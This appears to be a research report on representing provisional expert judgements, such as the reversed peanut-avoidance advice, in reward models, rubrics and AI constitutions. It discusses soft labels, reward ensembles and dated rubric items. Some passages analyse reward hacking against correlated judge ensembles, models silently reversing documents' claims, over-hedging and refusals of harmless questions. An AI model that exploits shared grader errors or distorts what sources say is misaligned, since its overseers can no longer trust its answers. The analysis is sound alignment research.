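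Models should still take expert disagreement into account. In this experiment the other assistant disagreed every time, whether the model was right or wrong, so its disagreement carried no information, but real experts disagree more often when the model is wrong. Suppose an expert is right 95 percent of the time, on the model's hard questions as well as its easy ones. A model that always defers to this expert would reverse 95 percent of its wrong answers and 5 percent of its right ones, a ratio of 19, and its accuracy would rise from 90 to 95 percent. With an expert who is right 80 percent of the time, the ratio would be 4 and the model's accuracy would fall to 80 percent. A model that always defers ends up exactly as accurate as the expert, so it should defer only to experts who are more reliable than it is on that kind of question. American fire investigators would not have been reliable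 enough to defer to on where a fire had started.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who revises a rubric whenever somebody objects to it. If 90 percent of the criteria are good, the rubric will get worse unless the developer is more than nine times as likely to change a bad criterion as a good one.

### Pretraining or alignment training?

Pretraining is the more likely source of old advice that models repeat from memory. Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, the public collection of text behind the open model OLMo 2, for the titles of the Cochrane reviews in their test. The older a review was, the more often its title tended to appear, because people had had more time to cite and discuss it. Guan and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the gradual decline they found. But this evidence is only a correlation, because neither team changed the pretraining text or compared a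 model before and after alignment training. The study of the COVID-19 guideline didn't make that before-and-after comparison either.

The models may readily agree with altered advice because of alignment training, since people tend to reward agreeable answers. Wu and colleagues found that further training on preferences made models better at resisting that advice, but this doesn't show what caused the problem. They tested only finished models, so its source remains unknown.

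Most of the experiments with documents and with pressure don't separate the two causes. Zeng and colleagues say that their results don't establish why models fail to incorporate changes fully. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier findings that alignment training can make models agree more with users, but they don't attribute the effect of outdated documents to it, because they varied the instructions and not the training. Tang and Lin also tested only models that had been through alignment training. No other study here separates the two causes for these three failures.

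The study by Zahraei and colleagues is the exception, because some developers release copies of a model from each stage of its training. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, had a faithfulness gap of 4.2 percentage points after it first learned to imitate example answers. The gap grew to 31.2 points after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that silently reversed a document's claim rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent.

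To find out whether safety training was responsible, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, one with the safety examples and one without. Removing those examples made the final model 7.5 points more faithful on safety-related topics, which include health misinformation, but slightly less faithful on factual and mathematical ones. The overall gap hardly changed, falling from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so safety examples explain some of the distortion on health topics but little of the total.

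The preferences themselves mattered more. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs to favor faithful summaries of unwelcome documents and repeated only the DPO stage, the gap fell by about half, from 21.6 to 10.7 points. A developer can therefore make a model report contrary findings more faithfully by changing which answers it is trained to prefer.

Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on outdated medical advice. Starting one would be fairly easy because OLMo's developers publish its training text and copies of the model from each stage of training. Someone could ask each copy about peanuts, hormone therapy and stents to see whether the old advice was there before alignment training began. Without such a test, a developer who finds old advice in a finished model can't tell whether training toward a stale target introduced the advice or only failed to remove it.

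## Representing provisional judgements in reward models

Suppose that in 2001 ten paediatricians compared two answers to the parent of an infant at high risk of allergy, one advising the parent to avoid peanut and the other suggesting introducing it early. If nine preferred avoidance, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula would fit their votes best by scoring that answer ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, higher than the other. If all ten preferred it, no finite gap would fit best, and training would keep widening the gap for as long as it ran.

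A lead of 2.2 describes the vote correctly, but the vote share is not the probability that the advice is right. The reward model learns the same lead from the eleven unanimous experts in the jury-theorem example whether they judged independently, which would justify a lead of 9.3, or all repeated one textbook, which would justify only 0.85.

Many developers don't even keep the vote share. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard training turns a preference of 0.51 and a preference of 0.99 into the same label. Developers therefore have to look beyond the votes for information about provisionality, meaning how open a judgement is to revision and what would revise it.

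Researchers have trained models with softened labels, groups of reward models, rewards based on patients' later outcomes, and extra weight on recent data. Setting labels from the strength of the evidence and giving each rubric item a date and source have so far only been proposed or used to test models.

### Soft labels

A soft label replaces a bare choice with a probability. If p is the probability that the first answer is better and d is its lead over the second, the loss becomes

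−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

which is lowest at d = ln( p / (1 − p) ). A label of 0.9 gives a lead of 2.2, a label of 0.6 gives 0.41, and any label below 1 stops the lead from growing forever.

Most work on soft labels takes p from annotators' votes. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), Singh, Tiwari and colleagues trained small classifiers on three collections of text and images that people often label differently. Compared with majority labels, soft labels reduced the distance between the models' probabilities and the annotators' votes by 32 percent on average, by a standard measure. Accuracy rose on one collection and stayed about the same on the other two. In a similar comparison, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.019 with soft labels and 0.082 with majority votes.

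The method also works in preference training. *VPO* (2024) converts the number of votes on each side into a soft target. This kept the preferred answer's lead finite, whereas it grew without limit under ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes an older fix that gives every pair the same finite target. This also keeps the lead finite, but it treats untested and well-tested advice alike.

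Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the spread of their votes is the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of something else. This is convincing for one of their datasets, on how polite requests sound, because people's reactions settle that question, whereas paediatricians' votes don't settle whether avoiding peanut prevents allergy. Collecting more votes can make matters worse. Laplace's rule, a simple way to turn counts into a probability, adds one imaginary vote to each side, so ten votes out of ten give 11/12, a lead of 2.4. A thousand out of a thousand give a lead of 6.9, even if the extra 990 paediatricians had all read the same guidance.

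A developer who checks a model's confidence only against majority votes might not notice that it is miscalibrated. In a toy example in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), three common ways of adjusting a model's confidence reduced its error measured against majority votes but increased its error measured against the underlying spread of labels. Calibrating to the spread of votes carries a similar risk if the truth differs from what the voters believe.

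Setting the label p from an evidence grade would prevent unanimous support from producing a reward lead that grows without limit. In the GRADE system, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence behind a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. A developer might choose a label of 0.95 for high-grade evidence and 0.6 for very low. Unanimous support for untested advice would then produce a lead of 0.41. This is still a proposal, and the difficult part is choosing the numbers.

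*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) tested how well evidence grades predict whether findings will last. The study used a US version of GRADE whose lowest grade is "insufficient". The researchers took 50 bodies of evidence that had eventually earned a high grade and cut them off at earlier points, such as after the first four trials. This produced 160 partial bodies of evidence, which reviewers graded without knowing the later results.

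Experts in an earlier survey had expected at least 86 percent of high-grade estimates to stay stable as new trials appeared, but 71 to 76 percent did, depending on the definition of "stable". They had expected at most 33 percent of estimates with insufficient evidence to stay stable, but 54 percent did under the strictest definition. When an estimate that stayed stable was compared with one that changed, the stable one had the higher grade only 56 to 58 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

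A developer can't use these figures as reversal rates. Gartlehner and colleagues counted an estimate as unstable if its statistical significance changed or its size moved too far, so a drug that turned out half as effective as it first seemed could be counted with one that turned out to do nothing. They also studied only questions with more than eight randomised trials and a high final grade, which excludes the peanut advice because it had no trial behind it. An evidence grade would still have shown that weakness, which a vote could not, but the values 0.95 and 0.6 are chosen rather than measured.

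Even a well-chosen soft label doesn't teach a model to express doubt. If a model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a reward lead of 0.41 for avoidance would train it to tell 60 percent of parents to avoid peanut when λ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1. When λ is 0.1, the figure rises to about 98 percent. In either case, the model wouldn't learn to tell parents that avoidance was the usual advice and that nobody had tested it. Developers have to teach that by comparing answers that differ in how certain they sound, or by writing the required certainty into a rubric.

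### Ensembles and distributions of rewards

An ensemble is a group of separately trained reward models, and the spread of their scores for an answer measures uncertainty. A distributional reward model gets a similar measure from one model by predicting a distribution of possible rewards for each answer, with mean μ and variance v.

Hahami and colleagues work out how training should use that range. They imagine an adversary who can replace the predicted distribution of rewards with a worse one, at a cost that rises with the distance between the two. They set the price of that distance equal to λ. The worst reward the adversary can then bring about is

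−λ · log E[ e^(−r/λ) ]

where E is the average over the predicted distribution. If the distribution is bell-shaped, this simplifies to μ − v/(2λ). For large λ the result is close to the average score, and as λ approaches zero the exact formula approaches the lowest score that any member of an ensemble gives.

The penalty discourages a model from writing odd answers that score well only because the reward models were trained on nothing like them. It would also have discouraged recommending early feeding in 2001. Suppose five reward models were trained on data in which many paediatricians recommended avoidance and few recommended early feeding. They score avoidance 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, and early feeding −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The means are 2.2 and 0. With λ = 1, the penalties are about 0.01 and 0.31, so avoidance's lead grows from 2.2 to 2.5. The penalty lowers the reward for answers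 with little support in the training data, even when they are correct. It is also imprecise, since Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from five members at about 71 percent.

Collecting more preferences would reduce this kind of uncertainty, which *RewardUQ* (2026) attributes to training on limited data. But if the new preferences came from paediatricians who shared the old belief, they would only make the reward models favour avoidance with more confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses uncertainty estimates during reinforcement learning, and checks them by measuring how accurately the reward model predicts scores on the half of the test examples where it is least uncertain. If the test scores contain the experts' mistake, this check will not detect it.

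Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a shared mistake matters. Suppose J judges have errors of equal variance s², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Then

variance of the average score's error = s² · ( 1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J )

expected disagreement = s² · (1 − ρ)·(J − 1)/J

Here disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, assuming that no judge is consistently harsher than the others on a given question. For ten judges with s² = 1:

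| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

As the judges' errors become more alike, their average gets less reliable and they disagree less. A developer who took low disagreement as a sign of safety would therefore trust the ensemble more as its reliability fell.

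Optimisation makes this worse because it searches for answers that score well. If a model writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score can overstate the answer's quality. Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on the average overstatement is 0.7 for independent judges and 2.2 for judges with a correlation of 0.9, assuming normally distributed errors and no constant bias.

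They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge scores the avoidance answer at 2.2. Its true quality might be 2.2, or it might be −2, with each judge 4.2 too high. Both cases produce the same scores and the same disagreement between judges. To tell them apart, a developer needs an outside measure of quality, and preferably two with independent errors, because noise in a single measure can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the judges. For the peanut advice, the first good outside measure was the LEAP trial.

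*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared ensembles of reward models whose members differed from the start of pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in their final training. It found that ensembles remained exploitable when every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding members brings the trained model steadily closer to the best achievable result if the members' errors are independent and unbiased. Reward models trained on the same profession's preferences are unlikely to meet that condition on the questions where the profession is wrong.

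### Rubric items with a date, a source and a grade

*Medmarks* (2026) describes HealthBench's accuracy tag as covering both factual correctness and alignment with medical consensus. In 2001 the advice to avoid peanut had official backing but was incorrect, and a criterion with that tag could not have shown that the advice met one standard but not the other.

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, criticise HealthBench for relying on expert opinion instead of stronger clinical evidence. They warn that this can turn regional habits and individual physicians' quirks into standards, and that automated grading may add its own biases. They think the problem is worst in poorer countries, because HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases and its criteria may conflict with local guidelines.

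Mutisya and colleagues' remedy is to tie rewards to clinical guidelines under version control, which records every change, and to include systematic reviews and GRADE ratings. Each rubric item would link to its guideline, and items with better evidence would count for more. The roadmap also includes "contextual override logic", presumably for places where a guideline doesn't fit, and feedback from patients' later outcomes. They don't report training a model with it.

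Linking items to guidelines would make many outdated items easier to find, but a guideline can be wrong, as the peanut guideline was. Version control would also have recorded the US vaccine committee's December 2025 change to its hepatitis B recommendation as an ordinary new version. Each item therefore needs to cite the evidence as well as the guideline, so that a developer can see whether a new version followed new data.

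A more serious flaw of weighting points by evidence is that it can still reward the wrong advice. If the peanut item were cut from 7 points to 2, a model would still earn points for telling parents to avoid peanut, because no other item rewards the opposite. The weighting would also penalise sound advice that nobody will ever test. An answer that sends people with crushing chest pain to hospital should earn full points, even though no ethical trial would randomly send some of them home. An item's importance and the certainty of its evidence therefore need separate fields.

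*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that software can write rubrics from a guideline. The program assembles a fixed collection of evidence around the guideline and generates questions from it. For each question, an AI agent identifies the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, searches the collection, and extracts criteria with citations. The published set has 92 questions on lung cancer and 1,691 criteria. Each question has on average about 12 criteria for what a good answer contains and 7 for unsafe errors.

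Because the evidence is fixed, a developer knows which version of the guideline the rubric reflects and can run the program again when the guideline changes. GPT-5 scored 0.72 on factual recall questions but 0.45 on questions where the evidence was sparse or conflicting. The other four models scored below 0.35 on the questions with sparse or conflicting evidence. There were only seven of these, so the exact figures mean little, but recording uncertainty in a rubric matters most for such questions.

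*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) scores AI agents partly on how well they judge and express the certainty of medical evidence. The agents search the medical literature to answer 65 questions based on 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, and a language model marks their answers. Most of the points are for the direction and size of the effect, relevant sources and harms. An answer also earns 2 points for a GRADE level within one step of the review's, 1 point for wording that matches the exact level, and usually 1 more for giving a reason the evidence falls short. The wording should be "may" for low-certainty evidence, "probably" for moderate-certainty evidence and a plain statement for high-certainty evidence. An answer loses 3 points for overclaiming and 2 for refusing a harmless question.

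All four agents lost the point for wording more often than any other, in 19 to 33 percent of attempts. In 78 percent of the answers that lost it, the wording was too strong. Yet 92 percent of the attempts that lost the point had named an acceptable GRADE level. An agent would write that the evidence was of low certainty and then state that the treatment "makes little or no difference". A rubric that scored only the grade would have missed this mismatch. Gumus drafted the rubrics alone, and physicians were still reviewing them when the results appeared, though a second model grader agreed with the first on 94 percent of decisions.

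The benchmark also records whether each review updates an earlier one. Of the 29 questions with a comparable earlier version, 11 had a changed conclusion. A training set could store the same information for every item. The peanut advice might then have gone through three versions (the grades are illustrative):

| Field | Version for 2001 | Version for 2010 | Version for 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
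| Criterion | Reports that paediatricians advise withholding peanut until age three | Explains that official bodies have dropped the advice to avoid peanut and that the best age to start is unknown | Advises starting peanut at four to six months, after an allergy test where needed |
| Patients | Infants at high risk of allergy | Infants at high risk of allergy | Infants with severe eczema or egg allergy |
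| Source and date | American Academy of Pediatrics, 2000 | Withdrawal of the avoidance advice, 2008 | US guidelines, 2017 |
| Evidence grade | Very low | Very low | Moderate |
| Depends on | The untested assumption that avoiding a food prevents allergy to it | The lack of a trial | The LEAP trial |
| Would change after | A trial of early feeding against avoidance | A trial of early feeding against avoidance | A larger trial that contradicts LEAP |
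| Certainty to reward | "A precaution that no trial has tested" | "Nobody knows yet" | "Probably prevents peanut allergy" |

Suppose the 2001 version gives 3 points for reporting the advice and 2 for stating that no trial has tested it, and deducts 3 for presenting it as proven. An answer that gives the advice and says without qualification that avoidance prevents allergy scores 0 out of 5. One that reports the advice as an untested precaution scores 5. Both answers would earn full marks on a rubric whose only line is "advises delaying peanuts until age three".

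The dependency field is also useful outside medicine. If items on the clique problem had listed the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a dependency, a developer could have found them all with one search in October 2026.

Filling in the fields for HealthBench's roughly 16,000 accuracy criteria would take about 1,400 hours at the pace of the physicians in ClinAlign (Lyu et al.), who spent about 5.4 minutes per question. The estimate is rough because the tasks differ, but the time seems modest next to that needed to review 700,000 responses.

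Models can learn from rubrics about evidence. In *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), clinicians designed criteria for how a model should find, appraise and apply evidence, and reinforcement learning rewarded each step of the model's reasoning for meeting them. Across seven medical benchmarks, these models did 5.8 percent better than models rewarded only for the final result. *Health-SCORE* also used its reusable health rubrics as a training reward. Neither experiment tested whether a model trained on dated and graded items adapts better after a reversal.

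### Scoring confidence against later outcomes

Instead of asking experts how certain an answer should sound, a developer could have the model state its confidence and then reward it according to what later studies find. Suppose a fifth of some kind of expert judgement is eventually reversed. A model that is always fully confident in these judgements has an expected Brier loss of

0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20

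and a model that is always 80 percent confident has an expected loss of

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

For any stated confidence c, the expected loss is 0.16 + (c − 0.8)², which is lowest when the model states the true rate of 0.8. The model can reduce its expected loss further by distinguishing judgements that are more likely to be reversed from those that are less likely. If half of them have a 35 percent chance of reversal and the other half a 5 percent chance, stating confidences of 65 and 95 percent gives an expected loss of about 0.14.

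The reward for giving the best answer instead of full confidence is small when reversals are rare. Full confidence raises the expected loss by only 0.04 at a reversal rate of 20 percent, and by about 0.008 at the 9 percent that Ruchon and colleagues found. A logarithmic score, which sets the loss to −log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, penalizes false certainty far more. If a model was fully certain of a judgement that later reversed, its loss would be infinite, so developers have to cap the score.

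Training with such scores has worked so far mostly for predicting opinions. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used reinforcement learning with Brier and logarithmic rewards to train model judges to state how likely people are to prefer one answer over another. The preferences came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge trained this way on paediatricians' preferences in 2001 could have predicted those preferences perfectly without learning anything about allergy itself.

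*CLR-voyance* (2026) comes closer to using real outcomes. It divides a hospital patient's record into a past and a future. A language model with access to both parts writes a question answerable from the past alone, a reference answer that at least one later event must support, and a rubric. The model being trained is given only the past as input and only the final score as feedback. This provides feedback within the length of a hospital stay, without waiting for a new trial.

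But the rubric reflects what the patient's doctors did next as well as how the patient fared. In 1988, a heart-attack patient's record might have shown that doctors prescribed flecainide and the extra heartbeats stopped, and a rubric based on that record would have rewarded the drug. One patient's record can't show what would have happened without the treatment. Patient outcomes are therefore a much better guide to whether a diagnosis was correct, which later tests can confirm, than to whether a treatment works.

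The evidence that settles such questions arrives slowly. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that immediate judgements can mislead when an answer's consequences come later, and for the peanut advice of 2000 the delay was 15 years. A developer could instead use old judgements whose outcomes are known, such as the 408 trial findings that Ruchon and colleagues followed to 2019. But current models were probably trained on text about many of those outcomes, so they could score well by reproducing them. A fair exercise needs either a model whose training text ends before the outcome or questions that haven't been settled yet.

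Data on whether an expert judgement held up exist only for judgements that someone tested again. If researchers mainly retest practices they already doubt, a reward model trained on the results would overestimate the chance that other practices will be reversed.

### Giving recent judgements more weight

The simplest way to respond to changing opinion is to count old preferences for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, did this in a method called non-stationary DPO. It multiplies the loss for each recorded preference by

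γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time at which someone expressed the preference, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller γ makes old preferences fade faster.

Suppose time is measured in years and the present is 2016. Ten paediatricians preferred avoidance in 2000 and three preferred early feeding in 2015. Each vote from 2015 has a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, each vote from 2000 has a weight of 0.46, so the ten count as 4.6 votes and still outweigh the three. With γ = 0.7, the ten count as only 0.05 of a vote, and early feeding wins easily.

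The same weights apply to everything else that paediatricians judged in 2000. Suppose ten of them preferred an answer that treated suspected meningitis as an emergency, and in 2015 one labeler chose the wrong answer to the same question. With γ = 0.7, that mistake outweighs the ten correct votes by about twenty to one. The weight in Son and colleagues' formula depends only on a judgement's age, although much of what doctors knew in 2000 is still true.

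The weighting also doesn't help before new votes arrive. If the only preferences about peanuts are ten unanimous votes cast in 2000, the loss still falls as the lead grows, whatever positive weight those votes have, so the weighting slows the model's learning from them but doesn't change what it learns.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with simulated changes of opinion. In one experiment, one reward model supplied the preferences up to a certain date and another supplied them afterwards. When the switch came late and most preferences had flipped, the method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. It did no worse than ordinary DPO when nothing had changed. But when 70 percent or fewer of the preferences differed between the two reward models, it only matched ordinary DPO. Reversals in medicine probably affect a far smaller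 share, so these results give little reason to expect a benefit there.

The team also added the date to each prompt, which barely helped. Ahmed and colleagues saw similarly little improvement when they gave models dated documents.

Later work has moved away from fixed weights. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that reward models and DPO assume stable preferences, and that developers need data collected over time to see whether and how preferences change. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes that a model infer current preferences from a few examples in its prompt and from how long people took to choose, so that developers needn't retrain it after every change. A developer could use this method to supply a few judgements made after LEAP, but would first have to know that the peanut advice had changed.

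A more selective rule would reduce the weight of the old peanut votes because a trial contradicted them, and leave the weight of the meningitis votes unchanged. To apply the rule, a developer needs to know what each judgement depends on, and the dated rubric items would record this.

### When a hedge should earn points

Rewarding models for admitting doubt could teach them to hedge every answer. A model might then tell a parent who asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism that the evidence is limited, just as it might tell a parent asking about peanuts in 2001. This would mislead parents about the vaccine and make the peanut warning less useful, because parents would learn to ignore it.

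A reward model should reward a hedge when the evidence for a particular claim is weak, the wording matches that weakness, and the answer still gives the best current advice. It should penalize a hedge when the evidence is strong, when the hedge covers the whole answer without identifying what is in doubt, or when the hedge replaces the answer.

| Situation | Answer | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
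| Peanuts, 2001 | "Paediatricians advise waiting until age three, but no trial has tested this." | Gains points, because it gives the advice and identifies the weak claim |
| Peanuts, 2001 | "The evidence is unclear, so ask your doctor." | Loses points, because the parent gets no advice |
| Smoking | "Smoking may cause lung cancer." | Loses points, because the evidence is strong |
| Crushing chest pain | "This may be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." | Gains points, because the diagnosis is uncertain but the right action is clear |

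The Brier score already penalises too much doubt. In the example where a fifth of judgements reverse, a model that assigns 60 percent confidence to every judgement has an expected loss of 0.20, the same as a model that is always certain.

A rubric can do this too if it contains enough well-established claims. On EvidenceAgentBench, an agent that wrote "probably" in every answer would have earned the wording point on only the 23 questions with moderate-certainty evidence, 35 percent of the total. The four agents earned it in 67 to 81 percent of attempts, and none of the answers they submitted was a refusal.

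However, the benchmark penalises overstated certainty more than understated certainty. An answer that puts the certainty two levels too high loses 3 points for the grade and the wording and another 3 for overclaiming. One that puts it two levels too low loses only the first 3. When Gumus hid the Cochrane reviews from the agents, 10 of the 17 failed answers examined understated the certainty of the evidence and 2 overclaimed. A developer who used this rubric for training would need to add a penalty for understatement, or the model could learn to express too much doubt because doing so loses fewer points.

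## Representing provisional judgements in constitutions

A rubric item affects the marking of one question, or of a few thousand if developers reuse it. A sentence in a model's constitution can affect every answer it gives, so an outdated medical fact could do more damage in a constitution than in a rubric. But developers can also use a constitution to set out how a model should treat facts that may change.

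Suppose a developer in 2001 wanted a constitution to cover whether infants should eat peanuts. A verdict rule would supply the answer: "Tell parents that avoiding peanut prevents peanut allergy." An authority rule would supply a source to follow: "Give the advice in official US guidance." A procedure rule would supply a method: "Weigh the evidence and say how sure you are."

A model that followed each rule perfectly would have given parents of high-risk infants similar advice in 2001 and very different advice later:

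| Date | Verdict rule | Authority rule | Procedure rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | Avoid peanut | Avoid peanut | Paediatricians advise avoiding peanut, but no trial has tested this |
| 2009 | Avoid peanut | No firm advice | Nobody knows yet |
| March 2015, just after LEAP | Avoid peanut | No firm advice | A large trial strongly favours early peanut |
| 2018 | Avoid peanut | Start at four to six months, after an allergy test where needed | The same, because of the trial |

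The verdict rule stays wrong until somebody edits it. The authority rule needs no edit, but it stays wrong until officials change their advice. The procedure rule does best here because the table assumes a perfect model. Zeng and colleagues found that real models often miss part of a change even when the new evidence is in the prompt.

Whoever edits a constitution can also abuse these rules by inserting a false verdict, which the model will repeat to everyone who asks. But if the constitution is public, a false verdict is easy to spot, because a doctor can object to the exact sentence.

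If a constitution tells a model to defer to a health agency, anyone who gains control of the agency can change the model's answers without editing the constitution. This would have happened with the hepatitis B birth dose in 2025, and the constitution's version history would have shown no change.

The easiest way to abuse a procedure rule is to tamper with the evidence. A supplement company can fill the web with favourable studies, and even one misleading document can overturn a model's correct answer. Violations of a procedure rule are also hard to prove. Two honest graders can disagree about whether an answer weighed the evidence fairly, and a developer who wanted slanted answers could exploit this disagreement.

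### Platform rules on COVID-19

Social media companies wrote rules like these in a hurry during the pandemic. Their rules determined which posts stayed up, not what a model would say, but the companies had the same difficulty putting unsettled science into a short text.

Facebook used verdict rules, which listed specific claims as false. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) was a dated public log of these rules. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other bodies, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of false claims it removed. Groups and accounts that kept sharing listed claims could also be removed from the platform. On 26 May, 107 days later, Facebook stopped removing the claim, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin.

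Nobody had shown that the virus was man-made. Facebook had treated the question as closed and now treated it as open, but it could not record that change in its list, because a claim was either on the list or off it. The wording also conflated being man-made with coming from a laboratory. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) describes the banned posts as suggesting that the virus emerged from a laboratory, which could also be true of a natural virus that a laboratory had collected.

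Helpfully, the log let anyone see when the verdict was added and removed, and deleting the verdict left the rest of the list in force, including the entry on the claim that vaccines cause autism. But the log included neither the evidence for the verdict nor what would change it. The effect of the mistake is also hard to judge. Fortune (2022) reports that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had removed 25 million pieces of COVID-19 content by July 2022, but that total covers every kind of claim.

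YouTube relied more on health authorities. Its chief executive at the time, Susan Wojcicki, told CNN that anything contrary to WHO recommendations would violate the company's policy, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact. In October 2020, YouTube also banned claims about COVID-19 vaccines that contradicted the consensus of local health authorities or the WHO (World Economic Forum, 2020).

In practice, the authority rule had to be supplemented with verdicts on specific claims. An older version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* warned that the company's rules might lag behind new guidance, and then listed dozens of specific claims it did not allow. One item banned any claim that a group or individual had immunity to the virus. Taken literally, that ban became indefensible once vaccines and infections had given most people some immunity. Even when health authorities updated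 their advice, YouTube still had to edit its own list.

In 2023 YouTube reorganised its medical rules. PatientEngagementHIT's *YouTube Revamps Medical Misinformation Guidelines for Video Content* quotes the company as wanting a framework that "holds up in the long term" as medical information changes. YouTube ended several COVID-19 rules that year and the remaining separate ones in 2024. A later version of its *Medical misinformation policy* drops the WHO and keeps only local health authorities as the standard. The company also softened its wording on vaccines, from banning claims that they "do not reduce transmission or contraction of disease" to banning claims that they have no impact on preventing disease. The new wording is easier to defend for a vaccine that mainly prevents severe illness.

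YouTube said it retired its COVID-19 rules because of the "reduced burden of disease". A rule can reasonably lapse because the danger has passed, but that doesn't show whether the claims it banned were false. Someone maintaining a constitution would need to record whether a rule was retired because the danger passed or because its facts were wrong, since only the second reason calls for retraining the model on new facts.

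The later policy still lists the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as one that contradicts health authorities. But since the CDC rewrote its page in November 2025, a video that states flatly that vaccines don't cause autism also contradicts an American health authority. YouTube is unlikely to remove such a video, presumably because its moderators would follow the listed verdict, in which case the verdict rule protects users from a failure of the authority rule.

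Some YouTube bans remained in force after YouTube retired the rules behind them. According to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*, YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told Congress in September 2025 that it would let back creators whose channels it had terminated under the retired COVID-19 and election rules. The COVID-19 rules had been gone for at least eight months by then.

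Alphabet's lawyers also accused senior Biden administration officials of pressing the company to remove pandemic videos that didn't break its rules. Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, replied that 20 Alphabet employees had given testimony and none had described coercion. He added that YouTube had removed roughly 200,000 videos between February and October 2020, while Donald Trump was president. Neither account is conclusive, because many of the answers Raskin quotes amount to "not that I can recall", while Alphabet's letter was unsworn and came within days of its agreement to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump. Either way, a company that promises to enforce official health advice gives the current government a reason to contact it about particular videos and the next government a reason to investigate.

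### How OpenAI's Model Spec handles uncertainty

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The release of 27 October 2025 contains examples of all three kinds of rule. The sample reply to someone who thinks the Earth is flat gives a verdict by stating that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. A sample paragraph against conversion therapy relies on the findings of "major medical bodies". But most of the guidance on facts is procedural. A model should look up information that may have changed, favour the positions with the strongest scientific support, and express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does.

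OpenAI lists five causes of uncertainty. One is outdated information, which can result from the model's knowledge cutoff or from rapidly changing circumstances. OpenAI's example is the population of Paraguay. Reciting the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 breaks the guideline because that figure is probably out of date, so the model should instead search the web and report an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025. But the newer figure is 14 percent higher, which is far more than a population normally grows in three years. At least one of the figures is probably badly wrong, and it may be the newer one, which is an estimate, while the older one is a count.

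None of the five causes clearly covers advice that is up to date and wrong. A model with web search in 2001 would have found recent official advice to avoid peanuts. Insufficient information is another of OpenAI's causes, but the model could have hedged for that reason only if it had noticed that no trial supported the advice. Adding a sixth cause, "experts agree, but on weak evidence", would prompt the model to check the evidence.

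### When confidence pays

OpenAI also ranks five outcomes. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking has no numbers, but illustrative values show how it could work. Suppose the outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −1.5, and let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. The expected values are

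confident answer: p − 1.5(1 − p) = 2.5p − 1.5

hedged answer: 0.7p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.5

no answer: 0

A confident answer is better than a hedged one when 2.5p − 1.5 > 1.2p − 0.5, which means p is above 1/1.3, or about 77 percent. A hedged answer is better than no answer when p is above 0.5/1.2, or about 42 percent.

| Claim | Chance of being right | Confident | Hedged | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
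| Smoking causes lung cancer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.69 | Confident answer |
| Avoiding peanut prevents allergy, judged in 2001 by the evidence | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.22 | Hedged answer |
| The same claim, judged by paediatricians' votes | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.58 | Confident answer |
| A guess at a rare diagnosis | 0.3 | −0.75 | −0.14 | No answer |

The two peanut rows differ only in where the probability comes from. If a model relies on the experts' votes, or a grader uses their consensus as the answer key, the ranking therefore encourages the model to be confident in the experts' mistakes.

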